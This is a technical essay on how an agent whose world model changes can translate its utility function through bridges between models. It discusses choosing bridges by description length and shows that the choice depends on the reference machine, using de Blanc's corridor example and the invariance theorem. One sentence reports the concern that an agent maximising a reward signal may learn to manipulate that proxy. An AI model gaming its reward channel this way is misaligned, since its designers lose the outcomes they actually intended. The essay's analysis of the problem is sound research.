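# Choosing between translations of world models by description length: dependence on the reference machine, and near-ties

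## Bridges between world models and the rule of choosing the shortest

In decision theory, an agent predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the action whose results it values most. It needs a world model, or ontology, to make these predictions. The model consists of a set of states that the environment can be in, with rules for how the states change and what the agent observes in each. The agent also needs a utility function to rank the results, which assigns a number to every state of the model. The agent's goal therefore depends on that model. When the agent finds a better model, which has different states, the old utility function doesn't assign numbers to them.

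This situation is called an ontological crisis. De Blanc (2011) introduced the term in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* with an example from physics. An agent that uses a classical model of physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, and its designers have defined that goal in terms of the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a more accurate quantum model, which may not refer to atoms at all. If it doesn't, the agent can't use its goal to evaluate anything in the new model.

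One way to keep using a utility function defined on an old world model is to build a bridge, which maps each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to a probability distribution over the old states. Many bridges are usually possible, and one proposal is to choose the one with the shortest description. Whether that is a good idea depends on how description length is measured and on how much shorter the chosen bridge is than the alternatives.

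### Why the goal needs a translation

An agent that ignores the states its utility function does not cover can end up basing its choices on unlikely hypotheses. The tutorial *ontology identification* gives an example in which programmers who know atomic physics but not nuclear physics build an agent to make as much diamond as possible. They define diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and the agent's model treats carbon atoms as basic objects. Experiments then reveal nuclei. If the utility function returns zero for every model without basic carbon atoms, the agent's choices will depend on whatever small probability it still gives to a world that has them, such as one in which an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating nuclear physics.

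The programmers wanted the agent to reinterpret "carbon atom" as "nucleus with six protons". Even this leaves open whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Carbon-14 has six protons and eight neutrons, and it forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier. The old model contained no neutrons, so the original goal doesn't settle the question.

De Blanc considers avoiding the problem by defining utility over the agent's percepts alone, since the set of possible percept sequences stays the same when the model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, takes this approach by maximising the values it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

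People seem to get through ontological crises fairly well. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest that this is because human values are expressed in terms of high-level models, of tables, chairs and persons, and so can survive a radical change in the underlying physics. They still list ontological crises among the open problems in the theory of agents that are part of their own environment, and leave open what should happen when the high-level model itself changes.

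### De Blanc's method

Let u be the utility function on the old model, O0, and let O1 be the new model. De Blanc looks for a function φ from O1 to O0. The direction matters because the agent starts from a state x of the new model, looks up the old state φ(x), and reads off its utility. This makes u(φ(x)) a utility function on O1.

He lets φ be probabilistic, so that one new state can correspond to several old ones in stated proportions. If φ(w | x) is the probability that φ assigns to old state w when given new state x, the translated utility is the average

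u(φ(x)) = Σ φ(w | x) · u(w), summed over the old states w.

To choose φ, de Blanc restricts himself to finite state models, which have a finite set of hidden states. At each time step, the model receives the agent's action, moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and emits an observation with probabilities that depend on the current state. A model with n states and s possible observations is fully specified by one n × n transition matrix T^a for each action a and one s × n output matrix A. Each column is a probability distribution. For example, column 3 of T^a gives the probability of moving to each state when the agent takes action a in state 3.

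De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are isomorphic (the same up to relabelling), φ should be an isomorphism, and if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one. He therefore fits the bridge φ jointly with a reverse bridge from O0 to O1, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. To predict the effect of action a in O1, one can map the starting state to O0 with φ, apply O0's transition matrix for a, and map the result back with φ⁻¹. This should come close to the result of applying O1's transition matrix directly, and the same should hold in the other direction.

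The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q it is Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)), which is zero when the two agree and grows as q puts less probability on what actually happens. Writing D for the sum of these divergences over the columns of two matrices, de Blanc chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σ D(T1^a ‖ φ⁻¹ T0^a φ) + D(A1 ‖ A0 φ) + Σ D(T0^a ‖ φ T1^a φ⁻¹) + D(A0 ‖ A1 φ⁻¹),

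with both sums running over the actions. (His printed formula has an extra factor in each of the two output terms, which makes the matrix dimensions disagree. The version above follows his description in words.)

He calls the method "ad-hoc". It covers only finite state models that share the same actions and observations, and it is computationally intractable for large ones.

### The corridor with one location too many

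De Blanc tried the criterion on a small example. An agent believes that it is standing in a corridor of four locations. It can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. In matrix form, with L and R for the two moves, the old model is:

```
T0^L = 1 1 0 0    T0^R = 0 0 0 0    A0 = 1 0 0 0
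       0 0 1 0           1 0 0 0         0 1 1 0
       0 0 0 1           0 1 0 0         0 0 0 1
       0 0 0 0           0 0 1 1
```

Now the agent discovers that the corridor has five locations. The matrices for O1 follow the same pattern with one more state in the middle, so three locations, rather than two, now look like "neither end". Intuitively, the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that it might arguably stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

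He searched for the two maps by hill-climbing, that is, by repeated small improvements from a random start. The search ran into several local optima. The best result of ten runs was:

```
φ = 1  0  0      0  0    φ⁻¹ = 1  0.014  0.001  0
    0  1  0.503  0  0          0  0.715  0      0
    0  0  0.496  1  0          0  0.270  0.283  0
    0  0  0      0  1          0  0      0.715  0
                               0  0      0      1
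```

The columns of φ represent the five new locations, and its rows represent the four old ones. φ maps each new end location to the corresponding old end, and the location next to it to the corresponding old neighbour. It maps the middle location to old location 2 with probability 0.503 and to old location 3 with probability 0.496. Composing φ with the original goal gives utility 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as expected.

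The fit is poor, for example, for the move left from new location 4, which leads to new location 3. The bridge sends new location 4 to old location 3, the old model moves that to old location 2, and the reverse bridge sends old location 2 to new location 3 with probability only 0.270. With logarithms to base 2, this term contributes about 1.9 bits to the sum, which is a little under 10 bits for the printed matrices. Some misfit is unavoidable because the old model's four states cannot distinguish all five states of the new model.

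The middle location splits almost evenly between old locations 2 and 3 because both models are symmetric. Reversing both corridors end to end and swapping the two moves leaves each model unchanged, so every bridge has a mirror image with the same score. This reflection keeps the new middle location in place and exchanges old locations 2 and 3, so the fit cannot favour either. The small difference between 0.503 and 0.496 is probably noise from the search. Prediction alone does not settle where the middle location belongs, because two mirror-image bridges with definite assignments fit equally well.

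For de Blanc's own goal this is harmless, since only the right end has any value. But suppose the agent's goal were to stand at old location 3. The fitted bridge then gives the new middle location a utility of 0.496. A bridge that sent the new middle location wholly to old location 3 would give it a utility of 1, and one that sent it to old location 2 would give it 0. Whether the agent would be content to stop there therefore depends on the bridge, which the agent's observations do not determine.

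### Measuring the length of a description

Occam's razor is the traditional advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, discuss it alongside Epicurus's older principle of keeping every theory consistent with the observations. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff combined the two by keeping every hypothesis and giving the simpler ones more weight. Applying either form of the razor to bridges requires a measure of simplicity, and the standard theoretical one is the length of a computer program.

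Grünwald and Vitányi, in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, define this measure using Turing machines, which are mathematical models of computers. Each machine can be thought of here as a program that turns an input string into an output string. If the machines are numbered T1, T2 and so on, a universal machine U can imitate any of them. Given the pair (i, p), U produces whatever Ti would produce from p. A program for U is a string of bits that U takes as input. To measure program lengths, one must first choose a universal machine, which is called the reference machine.

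The programs must also form a prefix-free code, meaning that no code word is the beginning of another. Without this condition, a reader of a long bit string cannot tell where one item stops. For example, 0000 might be 00 followed by 00, or 0 followed by 000. The code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 avoid the problem. If they stand for the numbers 1 to 4, then 0111100 can only mean 1, 4, 2, 1. Making a code prefix-free takes extra bits. A simple way to make any n-bit string self-delimiting takes 2n + 1 bits, and a better one takes about n + 2 log n + 1 (logarithms here and below are to base 2).

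In return, we can convert lengths into weights that behave like probabilities. By Kraft's inequality, a prefix-free code with word lengths l1, l2, … exists exactly when the sum of 2^(−l) over all the words is at most 1. We can therefore give a code word of length l the weight 2^(−l). Each extra bit halves the weight, so a bridge whose description is three bits longer than its rival's starts with an eighth of the rival's weight.

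The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes the reference machine output x and halt:

K_U(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }.

A string of n zeros has low complexity because a short, fixed program can print it given only n, which takes roughly log n + 2 log log n bits to encode. A string of n coin flips almost certainly has complexity close to n. For a function f, K_U(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, so the definition also applies to bridges. The value depends on the reference machine, but the values for any two universal machines differ by at most a constant that depends only on the two machines.

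The agent already has both models, so the relevant measure of a bridge's length is its conditional complexity given those models. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) defines K(x | y) as the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine also receives y as side information. For a bridge φ between models O0 and O1, this is K_U(φ | O0, O1), the number of bits needed to specify φ given complete specifications of both models.

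Conditioning on the two models can make the description of a bridge much shorter. If O0 and O1 are isomorphic and have a million states each, a table of which state maps to which is very long. But given the two models, a short program can search for a structure-preserving match and print it. The program stays short however the states are labelled, which is close to de Blanc's requirement that φ depend on structure alone. If a bridge follows no pattern in the models, its description still has to include the table.

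No algorithm can compute K_U in general, but writing an explicit program for a bridge and counting its bits gives an upper bound. Hu describes the normal practice as fixing a description language, constructing explicit codes in it, and using their lengths in place of the ideal quantity. In practice, then, we compare two bridges by comparing the shortest programs found so far for each.

### The selection rule

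Length alone cannot be the criterion. The bridge that sends every new state to old state 1 has a very short description, and it is useless. The remedy comes from the minimum description length principle, which charges a hypothesis for its own length and for its errors as well. Its usual form is a two-part code: first describe the model, then describe the data with the model's help. Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, state an ideal version, which selects the hypothesis H that minimises

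K(H) + K(D | H)

for data D. If several hypotheses reach the same minimum, they take the one with the least K(H).

Vitányi and Li derive this from Bayes's rule. The negative logarithm of the posterior probability of H is −log Pr(D | H) − log P(H) + log Pr(D). The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so the most probable hypothesis minimises the sum of the first two. They then replace the unknown prior P(H) with a universal prior, under which −log P(H) equals K(H) up to a constant, and treat the likelihood the same way. The second replacement requires the data to look like a typical random outcome of the hypothesis. A common practical form, which Hu also gives, keeps the ordinary likelihood and minimises K(P) − log P(x) for a probabilistic model P and data x.

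For bridges the parts go together as follows. Fix a reference machine U, a map class (the family of candidate bridges) and a record D of states, actions, next states and observations that the bridge has to account for. Then choose the φ in the class that minimises

K_U(φ | O0, O1) − log P(D | φ, O0, O1),

and if two bridges have the same total, take the one with the smaller first term.

The second term is in the same units as de Blanc's criterion. Measured in bits, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from p is the average number of extra bits per outcome needed to encode outcomes of p with a code designed for q. If the record contains N samples for every column of the matrices, in both directions, the expected value of the second term is N times de Blanc's sum, plus an amount that is the same for all bridges. (The reverse bridge adds only a constant to the length of the description, since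 a standard program can compute the best-fitting φ⁻¹, to any chosen precision, from φ and the two models.) So as the record grows, a bridge that predicts even slightly worse than another will eventually be rejected, however short it is. When two bridges are in a predictive tie, fitting both the models and the observations equally well, the second terms cancel and the rule reduces to choosing the smaller K_U(φ | O0, O1), a comparison that more data of the same kind will never change.

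This rule is a proposal that combines existing ideas. De Blanc supplies the composition and the measure of fit but does not mention description length, and Vitányi and Li wrote about hypotheses and data, not utility functions. Early discussion of de Blanc's paper raised simplicity as one of several "meta-preferences", alongside smoothness and symmetry. It suggested preferring, among the candidate utility functions on the new model, those that short and fast programs can compute. That preference applies to the translated utility function, not to the bridge. A simple bridge can produce a complicated utility function, and a very complicated bridge can produce a simple one, for instance by sending every new state to old states that all have the same value.

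Hu's own proposal is closer. He treats concepts as pieces of an agent's total experience and assigns each new part of that experience to whichever concept gives the shorter conditional description. Two agents can then align a concept by passing a short seed from which the receiver rebuilds the rest. But he uses the method to form and share concepts, not to carry a utility function from one model to another.

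Other recent work tries to avoid the need for a ranking. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Natural Latents* (2025), ask when one agent can guarantee that the hidden variables in its model are a function of those in another agent's model of the same environment. They give conditions under which the guarantee holds, and it still holds if the conditions are met only approximately. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes this as a first answer to the wider question of whether two models that make identical predictions must have internal variables that translate into one another at all. When such conditions hold, they can establish that a translation exists without any comparison of description lengths. They do not provide a rule for choosing between two translations that fit equally well, which is the proposed use of description length.

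## What the invariance theorem guarantees, and what it leaves open

When two bridges are in a predictive tie, which one the selection rule picks can depend on the reference machine. People usually answer this worry with the invariance theorem, which limits how much the description length of any one object can differ between two universal machines. But the rule has to rank two objects, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the ranking is the same on different machines.

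### The theorem and its proof

Müller, in *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible*, says that machine U emulates machine V via a string x if U(xp) = V(p) for every string p, where xp is x followed by p. In programming terms, x is an interpreter for V's language written in U's language. K_U(V) is the length of the shortest such x, and a universal machine is one that can emulate every other machine.

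The theorem says that for a universal machine U, any machine V and every string s,

K_U(s) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(s).

The proof has four steps:

1. Let x be a shortest string via which U emulates V. Its length is K_U(V).
2. Let p be a shortest program for s on V, so that V(p) = s. Its length is K_V(s).
3. Run U on x followed by p. Because U emulates V via x, U(xp) = V(p) = s.
4. So xp is a program for s on U, with length K_U(V) + K_V(s). The shortest program for s on U may be much shorter than this, but it can't be longer.

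Step 1 fixes x before s is introduced, so the same constant works for every s. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) recounts that Solomonoff published essentially the same result in 1964 and described x as the "translation instructions" from one machine to the other.

If V is universal too, the two machines can swap roles, which gives K_V(s) ≤ K_V(U) + K_U(s). Together the two inequalities confine the disagreement to an interval:

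−K_V(U) ≤ K_U(s) − K_V(s) ≤ K_U(V).

Landsman (2026), in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy*, states the two-sided version of the theorem with a single constant, the round-trip constant K_U(V) + K_V(U), which is the sum of the lengths of the two simulators. The larger of the two lengths is enough to bound how much one string's description length changes between U and V. The sum is the width of the interval containing that change, so it bounds how much the difference between two strings' description lengths can change.

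The constant is additive because a program for a universal machine needs to include the interpreter only once, however long the rest of the program is. Simpler languages can't include an interpreter this way. *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) reports the lengths of logical formulas for all 65,536 ways of classifying the 16 combinations of four yes-or-no features. A language with nine logical operators expresses each classification in at most eight symbols. With NAND ("not both") as the only operator, some need sixteen, and with only OR and NOT, some need thirty-five. These languages have no way to define a missing operator once and reuse it, so every occurrence requires extra symbols.

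Changing the language can also reverse which of two statements is shorter. "a or b" takes one operator in a language with OR and NOT, but three in a language with only NAND. "Not both a and b" takes three in the first language and one in the second. Universal languages can also disagree about order, because the invariance theorem limits only how much the gap between two lengths can change.

### The version for bridges

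A bridge's length is conditional on the two models, so the theorem has to hold when the machine receives side information y along with its program. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves a version of this for programs that need not be prefix-free, and the same argument works for prefix-free ones. The definition of emulation becomes stricter, since the prefix x must now satisfy U(xp, y) = V(p, y) for every program p and every y. The four steps then go through with y carried along unchanged:

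K_U(φ | O0, O1) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(φ | O0, O1).

Here K_U(V) is the length of the shortest prefix that works for all side information. This prefix can be longer than the one needed when there is no side information, but its length doesn't depend on the models, so the same constant applies to de Blanc's corridor of five locations and to a physical theory with a million states.

A probabilistic bridge outputs real numbers, which no program can print in full. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* counts a program as computing such a function if it returns the value to any requested precision. For a bridge, the program would take a new state, an old state and a number k, and return the probability φ(w | x) to within 2^(−k). This program is still a string of bits, so putting an interpreter in front of it works as before.

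These definitions also assume a fixed way of writing states as strings, which is a second arbitrary choice. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik raise this point about quantifiers, the meanings of words such as "most" and "some". Different ways of writing quantifiers as bit strings can put their Kolmogorov complexities in different orders, even though the invariance theorem applies. For bridges, switching from one computable encoding of the states to another changes each bridge's length by at most the length of the programs that convert between the encodings. As with a change of machine, the order of the bridges can still change within this bound.

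### What the theorem implies for the order of two bridges

From here on, K_U(f) is short for K_U(f | O0, O1). Suppose that bridge g is longer than bridge f by Δ bits on U, so that K_U(g) − K_U(f) = Δ. The least favourable case for this order is that V shortens g as much as the theorem allows and lengthens f as much as it allows:

K_V(g) ≥ K_U(g) − K_U(V)

K_V(f) ≤ K_U(f) + K_V(U)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

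K_V(g) − K_V(f) ≥ Δ − (K_U(V) + K_V(U)).

If Δ is larger than the round-trip constant, the theorem guarantees that f is also shorter on V. Otherwise, f may still be shorter on V, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Suppose f has 200 bits and g has 230 bits on U, and the emulation costs are K_U(V) = 40 and K_V(U) = 60. On V, f can then have anywhere from 160 to 260 bits, and g anywhere from 190 to 290. These ranges overlap by 70 bits, so f could still be the shorter bridge on V, or g could be shorter by as much as 70 bits. If g had at least 301 bits on U, f would be guaranteed to stay shorter, because g would have at least 261 bits on V and f at most 260.

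Changing the machine does not affect the misfit term of the selection rule, so if the two bridges fit unequally well, the same calculation applies with Δ as the difference between their totals. *Pushout Attachments and Conditional Complexity of Executable Models* (2026) proves a related result for programs that extend an existing model. If a score gives weight λ to description length, and two machines differ by at most c bits on every extension, then the best achievable scores on the two machines differ by at most λc, but different extensions may achieve them. As the paper puts it, the constant "does not make a choice from finite data canonical", and anyone running such a selector must still fix a machine, or at least a computable prefix code.

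### A machine that reverses the order

The overlap in the example comes from worst-case bounds, which leaves the question of whether any machine actually reverses a given order. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, state that one can always construct such a machine for two strings. For bridges, let f be shorter than g on U, and define V by

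V(0) = g

V(1p) = U(p) for every program p,

with no output on any other input. V is universal because it emulates U via the single bit 1, and U emulates everything else. Its programs are prefix-free because U's are. On V the bridge g has a one-bit program, so K_V(g) = 1. Every program for f must start with a 1 and continue with a program for f on U, so K_V(f) = K_U(f) + 1. Now g is the shorter bridge, whatever Δ was.

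How contrived is V? Emulating U costs V only one bit. In the other direction, U can emulate V with a prefix made of two parts. The first part is a set of instructions whose length c doesn't depend on g, and the second is U's own shortest program for g. The instructions tell U to read the program for g, then look at the next bit. If that bit is 0, U runs the program for g. If it is 1, U runs whatever follows as an ordinary program. U can tell where the program for g ends because programs are prefix-free. This gives

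K_U(V) ≤ K_U(g) + c.

If g has a one-bit program on V, then V's description on U can't be much shorter than g's. By the invariance theorem, K_U(g) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(g) = K_U(V) + 1, so K_U(V) is at least K_U(g) − 1. K_U(V) is thus the length of g on U, give or take a few instructions. Since this length is conditional on the models, it can be small even when the models are large.

This machine also shows that the bound from the round-trip condition can't be improved much. The round-trip constant between U and V is at most K_U(g) + c + 1, so the inequality above allows g to be shorter than f on V by up to K_U(f) + c + 1 bits. It is shorter by exactly K_U(f) bits, so a general bound could be tighter by at most c + 1 bits.

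Müller uses a machine of the same form to show how much can depend on the reference machine. He takes a string s of a million coin flips and a natural universal machine, which almost certainly has no short program for s. He then defines a second machine that prints s when its input is 0 and, when the first bit is 1, runs the natural machine on the rest of the input. Given random input bits, the natural machine prints s with probability around 2^(−1,000,000), while the second machine prints it with probability greater than one half. The second machine is also universal, and the theory gives no obvious reason to consider it the worse choice.

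Most people would reject Müller's second machine anyway, and they could object that the natural machine needs a prefix of about a million bits to emulate it, nearly all of them used for s. This objection is much weaker for short bridges. If g has a 30-bit program on U, then U can emulate the machine that reverses f and g with a prefix of about 30 bits plus the fixed instructions. Thirty bits is less than four characters of ordinary program text, and small compared with the hundreds of bits by which Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ, according to Bauwens and colleagues. So the shorter the bridges, the less contrived the machine that reverses them, which is awkward for a rule meant to find short bridges.

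### Reversals without rigging

A machine can favour a bridge without having the whole bridge built in. Bauwens and colleagues describe a milder change, which they suggest for keeping the constants in proofs small. It is like adding a function to a programming language's standard library. Take a universal machine U and a computable function A, and define a new machine by U′(1p) = U(p) and U′(0p) = A(U′(p)). The shortest program for any object grows by at most one bit, and applying A adds only a single bit. They then build a machine with room for a hundred such functions, each called by its own ten-bit code word.

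Suppose that on U the bridge f takes 200 bits, while the best program for g takes 230, of which 80 specify A and 150 specify an object h to which it applies A. On U′, g takes at most 152 bits: a 0 to call A, a 1, and the 150-bit program for h. If A is no use for describing f, then f takes 201 bits, so g now has the shorter description. U needs only about 80 bits plus some fixed instructions to emulate U′, well short of the 230 bits needed to build in g itself.

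De Blanc's corridor gives an even smaller example. Number the new locations 1 to 5 and the old ones 1 to 4. A natural way to shrink the new corridor onto the old is to send location i to 1 + 3(i − 1)/4, rounded to the nearest whole number. This sends 1, 2, 4 and 5 to 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the middle location lands on 2.5. Python's built-in function rounds 2.5 to 2 and the standard function in C rounds it to 3, and neither convention was designed with corridors in mind. So the same formula describes one bridge in Python and its mirror image in C, and in each language the other bridge needs a longer formula of this kind. In another style of program, the two bridges have descriptions of the same length, "subtract 1 from every number above 2" and "subtract 1 from every number above 3".

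Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves that for any finite set of hypotheses, the choice of universal language can put their description lengths in any order. A machine like V does this for three bridges by giving them the programs 0, 10 and 110 in any order, and passing any input that starts with 111 on to U. Muhlstein adds that no finite amount of data removes this freedom to reorder them, because it also applies to the hypotheses still consistent with the data.

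A standard reply to this dependence on the reference machine is that predictions based on different universal machines converge as data accumulate. Neth (2022) discusses this reply for the prediction of bit strings in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. After ten zeros, a natural machine has a shorter program for "zeros for ever" than for "ten zeros, then ones". On a machine that Neth calls "gruesome", the program for "ten zeros, then ones" is shorter. (The name comes from Nelson Goodman's "grue", a word for things that are green if already observed and otherwise blue.) If the next thousand bits are zeros, they rule out "ten zeros, then ones" on both machines. Neth objects that computable approximations to these ideal predictions don't always converge.

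The reply fails earlier for bridges, because it relies on the rival hypotheses predicting different observations at some point. Neth's two hypotheses do so at the eleventh bit, but two bridges in a predictive tie always predict the same observations.

### Which statements survive a change of machine

Much of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on the choice of reference machine. Bauwens and colleagues call a statement O(1)-robust if it stays true when the complexity function changes by a bounded amount, written O(1). For example, the joint complexity of two strings of at most n bits each is at most the sum of their separate complexities plus a term of order log n. Switching machines changes these complexities by at most a constant, which the logarithmic term absorbs.

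Other results become robust after some rewording. "Kolmogorov complexity is not computable" isn't O(1)-robust, because small changes to a function can make it computable or uncomputable. But the usual proof shows that no computable function stays within a bounded distance of the complexity, and this stronger statement is robust. On every machine, for every n, some n-bit string has complexity at least n, but this fails if one subtracts a large enough constant from the complexity function. The robust version is that for some constant c and every n, some n-bit string has complexity at least n − c, which is enough for most purposes.

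The statement "f is simpler than g", for one fixed pair of bridges, can't be rescued in this way. Changing two values of the complexity function by any finite amounts is a bounded change, so a bounded change can put f and g in either order. The machine V shows that such changes occur between universal machines, so the problem isn't merely technical. Bauwens and colleagues remark that if everyone agreed on one programming language, "x is simpler than y" would have an objective, though somewhat arbitrary, meaning.

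Stricter requirements on the reference machine might reduce the arbitrariness. The literature uses two. A machine U is optimal if, for every machine V, there is a constant c_V such that K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + c_V for all s. It is universal, in Solomonoff's sense and Müller's, if for every V there is a fixed prefix that makes U emulate V. Every universal machine is optimal, by the proof above, but an optimal machine need not be universal, because its short programs need not consist of a fixed prefix followed by V's program.

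*Some Questions of Uniformity in Algorithmic Randomness* (Bienvenu and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of an optimal machine that cannot emulate every prefix-free machine via a prefix. Adding one arbitrary bit to the end of every odd-length program of a universal prefix-free machine produces a new machine whose programs all have even length. The new machine is optimal because no description grows by more than one bit. But it cannot emulate a machine with programs of both even and odd lengths by adding a fixed prefix to each program, because the resulting programs would also have both even and odd lengths.

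Requiring an optimal machine to be universal as well does not change which complexity functions are possible. Bauwens and colleagues prove that for every optimal machine there is a universal one with exactly the same complexity function. They find a set of inputs that contains no shortest program, such as all strings that begin with a long enough run of zeros, and make the machine act as a universal one on those inputs, which leaves the shortest programs unchanged. They prove the same for conditional complexity with prefix-free programs, the kind that bridges need. Any ranking of bridges produced by an optimal machine is therefore also produced by some universal machine.

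This applies to the machine with even program lengths, which rounds every odd complexity up to the next even number. Two bridges that take 7 and 8 bits on the original machine both take 8 bits on the new one, so a one-bit difference becomes a tie. Bridges of 8 and 9 bits take 8 and 10 bits on the new machine, so the difference doubles. Bauwens and colleagues note that, without the prefix-free requirement, there are universal machines on which complexity takes only even values and others on which it takes only odd values. On any of these machines, no bridge is exactly one bit shorter than another.

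Some comparisons of length are O(1)-robust, but they concern families of bridges. Suppose the earlier example is extended to a pair of isomorphic models with n states each, for every n. Let f_n be the bridge that the search program finds, and let g_n be a one-to-one table with no pattern in it. The length of f_n stays below a fixed limit, while g_n needs about log n! bits, which is about 18.5 million for a million states. On every universal machine, f_n is shorter than g_n for all but finitely many n, and changing the machine can only change which n are exceptions. An agent that has just replaced its world model has one pair of models and one value of n, and it can't determine from the theorem alone whether that n is an exception.

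## How large the constant is compared with a bridge

The invariance theorem does not give the size of the round-trip constant. Most rankings of bridges would survive a change of machine if the constant were three bits, but the theorem would guarantee very few if it were a million. People have estimated the constant since the 1960s, but many of the published figures do not measure how many bits one machine needs to emulate another.

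### What Kolmogorov and Levin expected

Bauwens and colleagues quote Kolmogorov as doubting, in 1965, that anyone could choose a reference machine in a non-arbitrary way, but guessing that "reasonable" candidates would disagree by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. His example was the text of *War and Peace*. Its complexity is probably some millions of bits, so an uncertainty of a few hundred hardly matters.

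Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, wanted a smaller constant. He pointed out in 1977 that complexity often appears in an exponent, where he thought a constant had to be in the tens of bits to be acceptable in practice. Bauwens and colleagues give an example from statistics. An event with complexity C, and probability P under a fair coin, is roughly as strong evidence against the fair coin as a p-value of 2^C · P. With C = 100 and P = 2^(−1000) this is 2^(−900), and even if C is wrong by 300 bits, the result is at most 2^(−600). But with P = 2^(−150), the same error can turn a convincing 2^(−50) into 2^250, which is no evidence. The weight 2^(−l) of a bridge with an l-bit description is just as sensitive to errors in l. Ten bits change it by a factor of 1,024, and 300 bits by a factor of about 10^90.

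Levin described a way to construct concrete complexity measures. He expected them to differ from other natural ones by at most a few hundred bits, and in one version by no more than several tens. Ideally he wanted a difference of only a few bits, but he thought this would take a very explicit idea of what "natural" means. Bauwens and colleagues know of no later use of his construction.

### Interpreters that people have written

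The direct way to bound the number of extra bits needed to emulate one language in another is to write the interpreter and count its bits. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) does this in both directions for two very small languages, lambda calculus and combinatory logic. In lambda calculus, every program is a function, built by defining functions and applying them to one another. Combinatory logic has no variables and builds every program from two fixed functions, S and K. Tromp encodes S as 00 and K as 01, and puts a 1 in front of two programs to apply the first to the second.

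An interpreter for combinatory logic is therefore simple. It reads a bit, and if this is 0, it returns S or K depending on the next bit. If the first bit is 1, it decodes two programs in the same way and applies one to the other. This takes 130 bits in the lambda calculus, so no object's description is more than 130 bits longer in the lambda calculus than in combinatory logic. The same prefix works when the machine also receives side information, as it must for bridges. For the other direction, Tromp gives 617 bits, without a proof. The number is larger because an interpreter for the lambda calculus has to keep track of variables, and programs are longer in combinatory logic.

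The two overheads add up to a round-trip constant of at most 747 bits, and shorter interpreters may exist. The figure is for two closely related languages that Tromp encoded with brevity in mind.

Less similar languages need longer interpreters. *Binary Lambda Calculus* by Tromp gives an 829-bit interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with eight instructions that resembles a Turing machine, and leaves the reverse direction as an exercise. An interpreter for the binary lambda calculus takes 232 bits in that language itself but 650 bytes (5,200 bits) in C, according to the IOCCC, a contest for obscure C programs. A similar interpreter by the programmer Justine (2022) takes 521 bytes (4,168 bits) as an executable. An interpreter for C written in the lambda calculus would probably be much longer, since C has many more rules to implement.

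Bauwens and colleagues suggest that the constant is 10^4 to 10^5 bits for ordinary programming languages. They base this on early 8-bit computers, where an interpreter or compiler for a language such as Pascal could fit into several kilobytes. They call this only a rough analogy, and programmers of the time weren't trying to save every bit. Still, this is the range Kolmogorov hoped to exclude, and it applies to each direction separately.

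### Figures that are not emulation costs

Some well-known figures give the length of a language's universal program written in the language itself. Bauwens and colleagues quote 425 bits for Tromp's combinatory logic, although Tromp's 2006 paper has a self-interpreter of 263 bits. In *Combinator Golf*, Lynn gets 236 bits by using six basic functions instead of S and K. He also points out that the self-interpreter can trivially be made one bit long by adding a basic function X that decodes and runs any program, and giving X a one-bit code.

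These lengths measure how compactly a language can describe itself, not its distance from any other language. Every machine emulates itself with the empty prefix, so K_U(U) = 0 whether its universal program is one bit long or 5,495 bits long, the length Tromp reports for a universal Turing machine by Roger Penrose.

Other figures are constants in specific theorems, for one particular machine. Chaitin (1994), in *The Limits of Mathematics*, built a universal machine on the programming language LISP so that he could run and measure the programs in his proofs. One of his theorems says that a formal system with N bits of axioms can't exhibit a specific object of complexity greater than N + c, and he found c = 1,127. For a related theorem about the digits of the halting probability (the probability that a random program halts), the constant was 3,689. Each constant is the length in bits of a program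 that carries out the proof.

The figure of 1,876 bits that Bauwens and colleagues quote from Tromp is also of this kind. It is the constant c in

K(x, y) ≤ K(x) + K(y | x*) + c,

where x* is a shortest program for x. The inequality says that one can describe a pair by describing x first and then y with the help of x*, and c is the length of the program that joins the two descriptions. Chaitin's program for this took 2,872 bits. Tromp's took 2,288 in 2006 and takes 657 in his more recent account. Leuenberger (2024), in *Relaxing Levin's Coding Theorem*, asked on a mailing list how large the constant in another central theorem is. Tromp replied that not many people had specified a universal machine in enough detail to find out.

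The theorem that Leuenberger asked about relates a string's complexity to the probability that a machine outputs it when given random bits. He had noticed that a standard textbook proves it with a constant of only 4 bits, but for a rather contrived machine. Similarly, on the machine that Bauwens and colleagues build with room for extra functions, a version of the pair inequality with an extra logarithmic term has a constant of 20. The joining program is part of that machine, and another machine's emulation prefix may have to include it. A small constant in a theorem therefore doesn't show that the machine is close to others.

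### Running all the small machines

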